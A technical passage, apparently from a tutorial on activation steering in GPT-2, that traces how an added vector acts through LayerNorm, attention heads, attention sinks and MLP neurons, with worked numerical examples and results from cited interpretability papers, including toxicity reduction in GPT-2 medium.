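To measure the direct effect alone, the experimenter can add the steering vector but keep every later head and MLP block at its output from the unsteered run. The final residual stream is then the unsteered one plus $\alpha s$, so this doesn't need another forward pass. The experimenter adds $\alpha s$ to the recorded final stream, applies the final LayerNorm and unembeds.

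In the example, $u \cdot r$ becomes 4 + 3 = 7. If the stream is longer only because of the vector, $\sigma$ is again 2.5 and the logit difference is 2.8. The direct effect is then +0.8, the sum of the vector's +1.2 and the −0.4 from rescaling. The remaining +0.4 depends on the later layers. For a vector that changes only position 1, the same test must give zero at every later position, so it is a useful check on the code.

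The reverse test lets every component respond and then subtracts $\alpha s$ just before the final LayerNorm, which leaves $u \cdot r = 8 - 3 = 5$. If $\sigma$ falls back to 2, the logit difference is 2.5, so the later layers' responses add 0.5 when the vector is absent. The two effects add up to 1.3 rather than 1.2 because, through LayerNorm, each part reduces the other's effect when both are in the stream.

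Both tests let the final scale change. Rushing and Nanda also ran a version with the scale fixed, to separate the effect of rescaling from other effects. With $\sigma$ held at 2 in the example, the direct effect would be 3 / 2 = +1.5, nearly twice as large as when the scale can change.

You can also fix the scale throughout the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) recorded the mean and scale at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small and reused them while removing heads. As a check, replaying the recorded values in an otherwise untouched run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. The aim was to find backup heads, which take over when the main heads are missing. Fixing the scale improved the detection score from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had not created the backup signal.

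The same procedure would show how much of a steering effect depends on LayerNorm at any layer. It probably works best with short vectors. With the scale fixed, a long vector reaches every later block at full length, so the blocks receive inputs much larger than any they received in training.

### Why a large vector stops having a larger effect

In an ordinary run, LayerNorm prevents this. Every block reads a normalised input, and as $\alpha$ grows, the input at a steered position settles down:

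$$\text{LN}(x + \alpha s) \to \text{LN}(s)$$

Suppose that $s$ is as long as $x$ and at right angles to it. The sum $x + \alpha s$ points 45 degrees away from $s$ when $\alpha = 1$, 5.7 degrees away when $\alpha = 10$, and 0.03 degrees away when $\alpha = 2{,}000$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 therefore rotates the block's input by about 39 degrees, while raising it from 10 to 2,000 rotates the input by less than 6 degrees.

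The blocks' outputs therefore level off as well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final stream as the sum of the state at the injection layer, $\alpha s$, and a remainder $R(\alpha)$, which is the combined output of all later components. They prove that each entry of $R(\alpha)$ stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes, as long as the entries of $s$ are not all equal. Later layers therefore can't cancel the added vector once it is large enough.

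The final LayerNorm then limits the direct effect too. To extend the worked example, suppose that the vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream, and that the later components always contribute +1 in total without changing the stream's length. The scale is then $\sigma' = \sqrt{4 + 2.25\,\alpha^2}$:

| $\alpha$ | $\sigma'$ | From the vector | From the original content | From later components | Logit difference |
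|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 1.98 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 150 | 2.00 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 2.03 |

Without LayerNorm, the logit difference would keep rising by 3 per unit of $\alpha$. With LayerNorm, it rises, then falls and approaches 2, the value the unembedding gives for the vector alone. Comparing only $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 100$ would show almost no effect, even though the prompt has nearly stopped influencing the prediction at $\alpha = 100$.

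GPT-2 XL seems to behave roughly this way. When a very large vector is injected before layer 20, a trained version of the logit lens shows that the predictions at the steered positions are already settled at that layer. The later blocks still write outputs of ordinary size, but these are tiny compared with the vector.

Unlike the steered positions, later positions are affected only through attention heads, which read the steered positions after LayerNorm. This limits what the heads can bring over, and the later positions keep their own content. The model can therefore still write sensible text if the later positions don't need much information from the overwritten ones. This probably explains why Turner and colleagues could add "Anger" minus "Calm" with a coefficient of 2,000 and still get readable continuations.

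It doesn't explain everything, because their sentence-length wedding vector broke the text at a coefficient of only 100. They say they don't know why. At very large coefficients, a vector's direction matters far more than its length, so later layers may handle one direction much better than the other. Tracing both vectors at the same coefficients would be a good test of this.

### Why the same coefficient means different things at different layers

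The input a block reads depends on the steering vector's length relative to the residual stream's, and the stream gets longer with depth. According to *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (2023), the stream's length in GPT-2 XL grows fairly steadily from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5% per layer, which makes it nearly five times as long. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the stream's entries rises from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last.

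The post's favoured explanation is that LayerNorm makes old information hard to delete. LayerNorm removes the residual stream's length from each block's input, so a block can't easily write the exact negative of what is already there. Writing the new information slightly larger is easier. The OV matrices of GPT-2 XL's heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which partly supports this explanation and suggests that training built the growth into the weights.

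At 4.5% per layer, the stream before layer 20 is about 1.85 times as long as before layer 6. A vector of fixed length would need a coefficient 1.85 times as large at layer 20 for the same relative strength. Activation Addition complicates this, because it usually records a new vector at each layer, and the new vector may be longer too. The useful number to report is

$$\rho = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert s \rVert}{\lVert x^\ell \rVert}$$

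Recent work on newer models uses similar measures. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to a set fraction, from 0 to 1, of each token's own activation. Both papers do this because activations also grow with depth in newer models. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested.

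Moving the injection later shifts the balance towards the direct effect, even when the relative strength $\rho$ stays the same. In GPT-2 XL, a vector as long as the stream before layer 6 is less than a quarter as long as the ordinary stream at layer 41. The same $\rho$ before layer 20 requires a vector 1.85 times as long, so the direct effect is correspondingly larger if the direction is the same and the final scale changes little. Fewer blocks are also left to respond to it.

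A result from *Look Before You Steer* (2026) may be an example. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering worked at layer 22 but produced incoherent text at layer 24, where the activations were about 2.5 times as long. The paper attributes the incoherence to a push 2.5 times as strong. However, its coefficients appear to be multiples of the activation length. If so, the push was no stronger relative to the residual stream, and the lack of remaining layers may matter more.

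Relative strength also doesn't predict which vectors work. Turner and colleagues found that the lower-case vector " anger" minus "calm" has little impact at a coefficient of 10, even though it is not unusually short compared with the capitalised version.

Relative strength also varies between positions in the same layer. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that attention in layer 3 increases the length of the first position's activation from about 500 to 3,600, which is close to ten times the length at other positions. Activation Addition leaves that position unchanged. A fixed vector added at every position is only about a tenth as strong relative to the activation at the first position, so heads that attend mostly to that position pick up much less of the vector. Scaling the vector to each token's activation would restore the relative strength, but would make the vector added at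 the first position about ten times as long as the others.

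## Follow the vector through an attention head

Inside an attention head, a steering vector acts through the queries, the keys and the values. How much each matters depends heavily on whether the experimenter steers every position or only one.

### Steering every position

Take a head in the first layer after the injection, and treat the LayerNorm scale $\sigma$ as the same everywhere for now. The steering vector then adds the same amount to the head's input at every position:

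$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\,\gamma \odot (s - \bar{s})$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ is LayerNorm's learned scale, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The head's weights turn $\tilde{s}$ into a query shift $q_s = W_Q\tilde{s}$, a key shift $k_s = W_K\tilde{s}$ and a value shift $v_s = W_O W_V\tilde{s}$. GPT-2's bias terms are the same in both runs, so they are included in the unsteered query $q_i$, key $k_j$ and value $v_j$, where $v_j$ has also been multiplied by the output matrix $W_O$.

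The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ becomes

$$\frac{(q_i + q_s)\cdot(k_j + k_s)}{8} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j + q_s\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot k_s + q_s\cdot k_s}{8}$$

Softmax only compares the scores of different positions $j$ for the same $i$. The terms $q_i\cdot k_s$ and $q_s\cdot k_s$ don't depend on $j$, so they cancel. Only $q_s\cdot k_j$ can move attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, express this as a ratio between any two positions $j$ and $m$, where $A'$ is the attention weight in the steered run:

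$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{im}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}}\,\exp\left(\frac{q_s\cdot(k_j - k_m)}{8}\right)$$

The attention on position $j$ relative to position $m$ doubles when $q_s\cdot(k_j - k_m)$ is about 5.5. If all the keys are about equally aligned with $q_s$, the attention weights hardly change, however long the steering vector is.

Torop and colleagues leave rotary position embeddings out of this derivation. Models that use them rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so $q_i\cdot k_s$ generally varies with $j$. GPT-2 doesn't rotate its keys, so this source of error doesn't arise.

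The value shift is simpler. Attention weights sum to 1, so the head adds $v_s$ in full wherever it attends, and its output changes by

$$\Delta a_i = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v_j + v_s$$

The sum is the effect of rerouting, in which the head mixes the original values in new proportions.

This is exact only in the first layer after the injection. By the next layer, heads and MLP blocks have added their own responses, which differ between positions, so the key shifts differ too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured how quickly the shifts diverge in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing each token's shift in the residual stream with the average shift. In the layer after the injection, the cosine similarity was always at least 0.8. It then fell gradually, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the last layer. The cancellation is therefore probably less reliable in the middle of a long trace than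 at its start.

### Reading the steering value vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, introduced the name "steering value vector" for what the OV circuit makes of $s$. For GPT-2, it is

$$\text{svv} = W_O W_V\,\big(\gamma \odot (s - \bar{s})\big)$$

and $v_s$ is this vector times $\alpha/\sigma$. It depends only on the steering vector and the weights, so you can compute it for every head without running the model on any prompt. For a vector injected before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, that means 72 steering value vectors.

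You can read one of these vectors with the logit lens by subtracting the mean of its entries, multiplying by the final LayerNorm's learned scale and then by the unembedding matrix, and sorting the tokens by score. The factor $\alpha/\sigma$ doesn't change the order when $\alpha$ is positive.

This can reveal content that doesn't appear when the steering vector is decoded directly. Cheng and colleagues trained a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B refuse requests. Its directly decoded tokens included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", which have no obvious connection with refusal. After the vector passed through the OV circuit of one head in layer 16, the top 20 tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". A head in layer 17 gave incoherent top tokens, but flipping the sign of its steering value vector revealed words related to harm. That head was counteracting the steering, so it's worth checking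 the bottom of each list as well as the top.

The published examples are selections from each head's top 20 tokens, and with 72 heads some lists will look relevant by chance. Repeating the analysis with random vectors of the same length would show how often this happens. The ranking also ignores size, so a head with a very relevant list may write almost nothing. The dot product of $v_s$ with the direction of the chosen logit difference gives the size, but only for the head's direct contribution to the output.

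### Where GPT-2's LayerNorm breaks the cancellation

In an ordinary run, LayerNorm divides each position by its own scale. The vector's contribution to the key at position $j$ is proportional to $1/\sigma'_j$, where $\sigma'_j$ is the scale at that position in the steered run. Because this contribution varies with $j$, it no longer cancels completely. The steering also rescales the original content by a different factor at each position.

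The values have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues, who keep the scale in their derivation, show that the head still writes a multiple of the steering value vector, but that the multiple depends on where it attends:

$$\alpha\, c_i\,\text{svv}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \frac{A'_{ij}}{\sigma'_j}$$

How serious this is depends on how much the scale varies. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the scale is fairly constant in GPT-2 small, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. The cancellation should therefore hold reasonably well among ordinary positions but fail between the first position and the rest. If the first position's scale is ten times as large, roughly the ratio Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, a uniform vector shifts the first position's key only a tenth as much as the other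 keys.

Heimersheim also found that the scale matters more for the values than for the queries and keys. When he removed LayerNorm step by step, he had to remove it from the value side separately and later to keep training stable. Only the value side needed an exception for end-of-text tokens. This suggests taking particular care with $c_i$.

The approximation can be tested more fairly on the copy of GPT-2 from which Heimersheim gradually removed the LayerNorms than by replacing every scale with a fixed average at once. When he tried the latter, the model broke so badly that fine-tuning couldn't repair it. The gradually modified copy has a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary copy fine-tuned on the same schedule. Without LayerNorm, the key shift must cancel exactly in the first layer after the injection. If a uniform vector moves attention much less in this copy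 than in ordinary GPT-2, the varying scale is a likely cause, although fine-tuning may also have changed the heads. Baroni and colleagues' versions without LayerNorm allow the same comparison in the larger sizes.

### Steering one position

Now suppose that only position $p$ has the vector, as with the wedding vector. Queries at later positions don't change, at least in the first layer after the injection, and neither do the other keys. The score for $p$ changes by

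$$\delta_i = \frac{q_i\cdot k_s}{8}$$

and no other score changes with it, so nothing cancels. The new attention weight on $p$ is

$$A'_{ip} = \frac{A_{ip}\,e^{\delta_i}}{1 - A_{ip} + A_{ip}\,e^{\delta_i}}$$

A head that gave $p$ 5% of its attention gives it 28% if $\delta_i = 2$, and 0.7% if $\delta_i = -2$. Its output changes by

$$\Delta a_i = A'_{ip}\,v_s + (A'_{ip} - A_{ip})(v_p - \bar{v}_i)$$

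where $v_p$ is the original value at position $p$, and $\bar{v}_i$ is the average value at the other positions, weighted by the original attention. The new attention weight multiplies $v_s$, so the key shift determines how much of the steering value vector the head carries forward. A study that looked only at OV circuits would miss this, even if the head did nothing but copy the vector.

Part of $\delta_i$ doesn't depend on the prompt. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, so $\delta_i$ includes the term $b_Q\cdot k_s/8$, which is the same for every later position. If this term is large and positive, every later position attends more to the steered position, whatever the text. Apart from the LayerNorm scale, you can calculate the term from the weights and the steering vector alone.

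Many designs fall between these two extremes. If someone steers only the generated text, the key shift cancels among the generated tokens but not between them and the prompt. If someone steers every position except the first, the shift does not cancel between the first position and the others.

### A head with two tokens

Consider a head that can attend to two tokens and gives them scores of 1 and 0, after the division by 8. Softmax turns these into weights of $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ and $0.27$. Different kinds of steering change the scores and the output as follows:

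| Steering | Scores | Attention weights | Amount of $v_s$ written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0 |
| Both tokens, key shift of +2 | 3, 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 1 |
| Both tokens, query term of −1 and +1 | 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1 |
| First token only, attention held fixed | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73 |
| First token only, key shift of +1 | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both tokens, key shift of +2, first token's scale ten times as large | 1.2, 2 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.72 |

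A uniform key shift does not change the attention weights, but the query term reverses them. The last row shows that LayerNorm can make the key shift uneven. The first token receives a shift of only +0.2 instead of +2, so the head now gives more weight to the second token, although the experimenter added the same vector to both.

Rerouting and the value shift can also nearly cancel each other. Suppose the first token's value would add 2 to the logit difference if it had all the attention, the second token's value adds nothing, and $v_s$ adds 1. Without steering, the head contributes $0.73 \times 2 = 1.46$. With steering, the weights reverse and the head contributes $0.27 \times 2 + 1 = 1.54$. The change is only +0.08, because rerouting removes 0.92 and the value shift adds 1. Ranking heads by their change in output would put this head near the bottom, even though the steering vector has two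 large effects on it.

### Three tests that separate the routes

Interventions can separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues use three, which are easiest to interpret in this order:

1. **Freeze the attention patterns.** Run the model without steering and record every head's attention weights. Then run it with steering, but overwrite the weights in every layer with the recorded ones. Whatever effect remains doesn't need attention to move. In the two-token example, the change rises from +0.08 to +1.
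2. **Freeze the values.** Do the same with the values, and let the attention weights respond to the steering. This leaves the effect of rerouting, plus anything that bypasses attention. In the example, the change is −0.92.
3. **Remove only the steering value vector.** Run the model with steering, but subtract $\tilde{s}$ from the input to each head's value weights. The queries and keys still receive the vector. So do the MLP blocks, and the values still change if earlier heads or MLP blocks have responded to it.

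Comparing the last two tests shows how the vector reaches the values. If freezing the values removes most of the steering effect but subtracting $\tilde{s}$ removes little, the content that drives the effect reaches the heads in processed form. If both remove about the same amount, the heads are mostly copying the vector itself. For the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues tested, freezing attention removed about 9% of the steering effect on average, much less than either of the other two tests.

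They were generating text, so they alternated steered and unsteered passes for each new token. With fixed text, one pass of each kind is enough. In GPT-2, the subtraction in the third test must use the scale $\sigma'_j$ from the steered run at each position. An average scale would leave some of the vector in place at most positions and remove far too much at the first position.

The effects that remain after freezing attention and after freezing values needn't add up to the total. When only the first token in the example has the vector, and its key shift is +1, the head writes $0.88\,v_s$ plus a rerouting term. Freezing attention leaves $0.73\,v_s$, and freezing values leaves only the rerouting term. The missing $0.15\,v_s$ appears only when the attention weight and the value change together. Effects also combine across layers, so if freezing attention removes 9% of the effect, much of the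 other 91% may come from the MLP blocks or the direct effect rather than from values.

Two checks can catch errors in the code. First, if you steer one position and freeze both the attention patterns and the values in every later layer, nothing can change at later positions. The second check uses the method from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* of adding the vector to the input of only the query, key or value weights of a single head. If you add the same $\tilde{s}$ to the key input at every position, after LayerNorm, the head's attention pattern must stay exactly the same in GPT-2.

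### The attention sink at the first token

Many of GPT-2's heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small on 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 3 to 10 (counting from zero), tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56% of their attention on average.

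Their explanation starts from the query bias, which adds a term $b_Q\cdot W_K x_j$ to the attention score. This term raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query. It is exceptionally large at the first position because the first layer's MLP block turns that position's embedding into a vector with very large values on a few coordinates, and the key weights of most later heads map those coordinates to a direction aligned with the query bias.

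They tested this by changing one component at a time and measuring the attention on the first position:

| Change | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position embeddings after the first MLP block | 0.557 |
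| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove three columns of the key weights, at the large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Remove three random columns of the key weights | 0.563 |

Very strong evidence indicates that the sink depends on position rather than on the token. The query bias and the three coordinates clearly contribute to the sink, but a substantial sink remains without either, so they explain only part of it.

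An experiment in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) appears to conflict with this. Li fixed the three largest coordinates of the residual stream at zero or their median throughout GPT-2 small, and the sink didn't weaken (0.547 before and 0.550 after). The same intervention almost eliminated the sink in Llama-3-8B. The sink may have survived in GPT-2 because removing the coordinates from the stream also makes the first position's vector much shorter, so LayerNorm amplifies what is left of the position signal. Removing columns of the key weights doesn't have this side effect. Li's test also used only eight sequences.

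The wedding vector is at position 1, right after the attention sink at the end-of-text token. If the average head gives 56% of its attention to position 0, the other 30 or so positions share 44%, or about 1.5% each. A typical head would then carry forward only about $0.015\,v_s$. The wedding vector may work through the sum of many such small contributions, or it may depend on a few heads that attend to position 1 much more than average, or on a key shift that attracts attention to that position. This estimate comes from GPT-2 small, whereas the wedding vector was used in GPT-2 XL.

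Without the end-of-text token, the vector would be on the sink itself, and LayerNorm would shrink it to about a tenth of its original size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes an extreme version of this in Llama and Qwen models, where normalisation turns such positions into sparse inputs that are nearly the same for every prompt. But the sink also receives far more attention than an ordinary position. The average head gives it 56% of its attention, so it would carry forward about $0.056\,v_s$, nearly four times as much as from an ordinary position. It is therefore important to report whether the software adds a start token.

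The vector could also create or weaken a sink. If $s$ has large entries on the coordinates that produce the position signal, later tokens will attend more or less to the steered position for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Li identifies these coordinates as 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2 small. A vector is most likely to have large entries there if one of its two recordings came from the first position and the other didn't. Subtracting recordings from the same position, as Activation Addition does, should remove most of the problem.

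The sink also matters when every position has the vector. Li found that some heads in GPT-2 small, including 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1, give the first token 79 to 97% of their attention on ordinary text. If the first token's scale is ten times as large as elsewhere, a head that gives it 97% of its attention writes only $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.1 \approx 0.13\,v_s$. But when a sequence of random tokens appears twice, heads of this type give 84 to 93% of their attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. They would then write more than $0.85\,v_s$. With the same coefficient, the steering vector could therefore have several times as much effect through these heads on repetitive text as on ordinary text.

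### Steering by moving attention

Work on query-space steering shows that the query and key paths can matter a lot, although the results for refusal vectors might suggest that they hardly matter when every position has the vector. Torop and colleagues developed DISCO, a method that adds vectors directly to the queries or values inside the heads. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using a language model to score how strongly the responses showed a target behaviour, from 1 to 4.

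Steering only the queries increased corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in the Llama model more than steering only the values did. Query steering raised the score from 1.94 to 3.29, compared with 2.93 for value steering and 2.78 for an ordinary vector in the residual stream. A vector in the queries can act only by changing where the heads attend, so changing attention was enough to change the behaviour. Query steering was less effective for power-seeking in the Gemma model, where it raised the score only from 1.62 to 1.73, while value steering raised it to 2.57.

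A second result from the same paper may explain why freezing attention often has so little effect. Torop and colleagues prove that adding a vector to the normalised input of an attention layer is the same as steering its queries and values with a single shared coefficient. But when they steered the two separately, they could raise the query coefficient three to eight times as high as the value coefficient before text quality suffered. A vector added to the residual stream has only one coefficient, so its effect on the values probably limits how large that coefficient can be, and the queries then receive much less steering than they could without harming the text. If this is right, the small effect of freezing attention reflects how people normally set the coefficient and doesn't show that attention is unimportant to the behaviour.

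Whether query or value steering works better also depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the Llama model did better with query steering (84.4% correct) than with value steering (79.0%). When it had to write its own answers, value steering was far better (83.1% against 65.8%). Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering benefits from having both answers in the prompt, because it can shift attention from one to the other. This is a reason to trace the vector in GPT-2 on prompts that contain one of the candidate words as well as prompts that contain neither.

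Moving attention can also make a model less accurate. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that query steering reduced the Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one example, the steered model claimed that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did. They also found that steering tends to move attention away from a head's "focus set", the tokens that receive the top 80% of its attention, and toward the other tokens.

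Since only $q_s\cdot(k_j - k_m)$ changes attention, they could target the harmful part of the query vector. They found the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens, and removed these directions from the query vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. Accuracy on the mathematics problems recovered to 66.6%, and the corrigibility score hardly changed (3.19 instead of 3.22). A blunter version, which removed the main directions in which all keys vary, eliminated most of the steering effect even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variation.

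This is good evidence that moving attention can both produce a behaviour and damage other abilities. But a query vector can act only by moving attention, so the result doesn't show that attention has the same role when the vector is in the residual stream. Luo and colleagues leave that question open because such a vector changes the queries, keys, values and MLP blocks at once. The freezing tests are one way to investigate it.

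The sink would complicate any such investigation in GPT-2. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention has a focus set of one token, and that token carries no useful information about the prompt. The first key also points in an unusual direction, so $q_s\cdot(k_0 - k_j)$ may well be the largest difference for many heads. A uniform steering vector could then move attention to or from the sink in many heads at once, weakening or strengthening their ordinary functions. When comparing attention weights between the steered and unsteered runs, it makes sense to report the change in the sink's share separately from changes among the other tokens.

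## Follow the vector through an MLP block, with toxicity in GPT-2 medium as the case

A steering vector can change an MLP block's output only by changing how strongly the block's neurons fire. If the experimenter steers only one position, the vector affects neurons at later positions only through what attention heads carry over from that position.

### Keys, values and biases

An MLP block has almost the same form as a key-value memory, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). A conventional key-value memory applies softmax, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight on the others. GPT-2's MLP blocks don't use softmax, so any number of neurons can fire at once. The paper conjectured that each neuron's key weights detect a pattern in the text and that its value weights, called its value vector, represent the tokens likely to follow that pattern.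 A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), found that value vectors throughout the network often promote a small set of related words.

Write $z_j = k_j\cdot \text{LN}(x) + b_j$ for the input of neuron $j$, and $g$ for GELU as before. The value vectors $v_j$ are the same in the steered and unsteered runs, and so is the block's output bias, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in the formula. Subtracting one run from the other therefore leaves

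$$\Delta m = \sum_j \big[g(z'_j) - g(z_j)\big]\,v_j$$

This hardly restricts what the block can write, because the 4,096 value vectors in a layer of GPT-2 medium can probably combine into any direction in the 1,024-dimensional stream. It's still very useful, because it lets you divide any change in the block's output exactly among its neurons.

LayerNorm affects the neuron's input $z_j$ in two ways. Write $\tilde{s}$ for the steering vector after LayerNorm's centring and scaling, as in the attention equations but with the steered scale $\sigma'$, and $\tilde{b}_j$ for the neuron's bias plus the part that comes from LayerNorm's learned shift. If nothing else in the stream has changed,

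$$z'_j = k_j\cdot\tilde{s} + \tilde{b}_j + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(z_j - \tilde{b}_j)$$

The term $k_j\cdot\tilde{s}$ is the push from the steering vector. The fraction $\sigma/\sigma'$ shrinks the original content, which moves the neuron's input towards its bias. If steering makes $\sigma$ 1.25 times as large, an input of 2 that includes a bias of −1 falls to 1.4, even if the push is zero.

### Why the same push can do a lot or almost nothing

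GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. As the input increases, the output falls to a minimum of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, then rises.

A push of +2 on a neuron at −1 raises its output from −0.16 to 0.84, a change of +1.0. The same push on a neuron at −4 leaves it well below the threshold, and its output falls slightly, from almost exactly zero to −0.05.

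The effect also need not grow in proportion to the coefficient. The table gives the change in each neuron's output if each unit of $\alpha$ pushes its input by 2, leaving out the rescaling:

| Coefficient | Neuron starting at −1 | Neuron starting at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +3.15 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +5.16 | +1.95 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the second neuron would seem to have no role in steering, but at $\alpha = 3$ it has a large one. Reversing the vector doesn't reverse the effect on the first neuron, since coefficients of 1 and −1 both raise its output, which starts close to GELU's minimum. In a real run, LayerNorm eventually limits the vector's effect at steered positions, so the outputs don't keep growing as $\alpha$ increases.

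Estimating a neuron's response from the slope of GELU at its starting point can get even the sign wrong. At −1 the slope is −0.083, which predicts a change of −0.17 for a push of +2, but the true change is +1.0. It is safer to record the activations in the steered and unsteered runs and subtract them.

### Rank the neurons, then freeze them

To rank neurons by their direct effect on a logit difference, multiply each one's change in activation by the effect of its value vector:

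$$C_j = \big[g(z'_j) - g(z_j)\big]\;\frac{u\cdot v_j}{\sigma'_{\text{final}}}$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the logit difference after folding in the final LayerNorm, and $\sigma'_{\text{final}}$ is the final LayerNorm's scale in the steered run. The scores of all neurons in a block add up to the block's direct contribution. You can compute $u\cdot v_j$ once from the weights, but you have to measure the bracketed term for each prompt.

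The score applies only at the position where you read the logits. With the wedding vector, a neuron's output at the steered position must first pass through an attention head. For a given head with fixed attention weights, $A_{ip}W_O W_V v_j$ replaces $v_j$ in the score, where $p$ is the steered position and $i$ is the position being predicted. The score must also include the scale of the head's LayerNorm.

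A high score is only a reason to test a neuron. The test has three parts:

1. Run the model with steering, but hold the top-ranked neurons at their unsteered activations. Measure how much of the steering effect disappears.
2. Do the same with equally many neurons drawn at random from the same layers.
3. Run the model without steering, but give the top-ranked neurons their steered activations. Measure how much of the effect appears.

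If freezing the neurons removes much less than their scores predict, later components probably compensate for the loss. If it removes much more, the neurons also act through later layers.

A short list of neurons can be misleading because GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, and many small changes can add up. Suppose one neuron's activation changes by +1.0 and its value vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference per unit, for a total of +0.5. Suppose 5,000 other neurons each change by −0.05, and their value vectors each subtract 0.002 per unit. Together they also add +0.5, but none of them would appear in a list of the top hundred. It therefore helps to freeze successively larger groups, from ten neurons to all of them, and plot the result.

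### Toxic neurons and the last-layer subtraction

The most detailed neuron-level work on a steerable property in GPT-2 is about toxicity in GPT-2 medium. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) began with a linear probe, a single direction $W_{\text{Toxic}}$ that separates toxic from non-toxic text. They trained it on a dataset of 561,808 labelled comments, with the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all positions, as input. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

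They then searched all the MLP blocks for the value vectors most similar to the probe. Many of these promote toxic words when multiplied by the unembedding. The value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and the one for neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". They also extracted the main directions of variation among 128 such vectors.

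To test these directions, they subtracted one at a time from the residual stream while GPT-2 medium continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the results. The last row is a copy of the model after preference training, without any subtraction:

| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
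| The probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Main direction of 128 toxic value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| None, after preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

For example, the original model's top candidate after "Holy" was a swear word. With the value vector of neuron 770 subtracted, the top two were "Cow" and "Grail".

These are clear steering effects, but they don't show that a steering vector works through toxic neurons. The team subtracted the vector at the last layer, where at most one of the model's 24 MLP blocks could still process the change. The vector therefore acts almost entirely through the unembedding, and lowers the logit of each toxic word by roughly $\alpha\,u_w\cdot v$ at every position. In principle, subtracting a fixed penalty from the logit of each toxic word could do the same.

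Subtracting a neuron's value vector also differs from switching the neuron off. Subtraction removes the same amount whether or not the neuron has fired, while switching the neuron off removes $g(z_j)\,v_j$, which is large in some contexts and close to zero in most.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* reports an intervention on the neurons themselves, in which increasing the weight of only 10 value vectors in GPT-2 reduced the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. This is good evidence that neuron activations can control toxicity, but it still doesn't show that a steering vector changes those activations.

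A steering vector changes a neuron's activation through $k_j\cdot\tilde{s}$, so its effect depends on the neuron's key. Lee and colleagues selected neurons by their value vectors, which determine what a neuron writes. Suppose you subtract the probe before layer 10. Ignoring the effects of the layers in between, this reduces the input of neuron 770 in layer 19 only if the neuron's key has a positive dot product with the probe. If the key and the probe are at right angles, the neuron may fire as strongly as before, while the subtracted vector offsets what it writes. Toxicity would fall in both cases, but freezing the neuron would affect the result only in the first.

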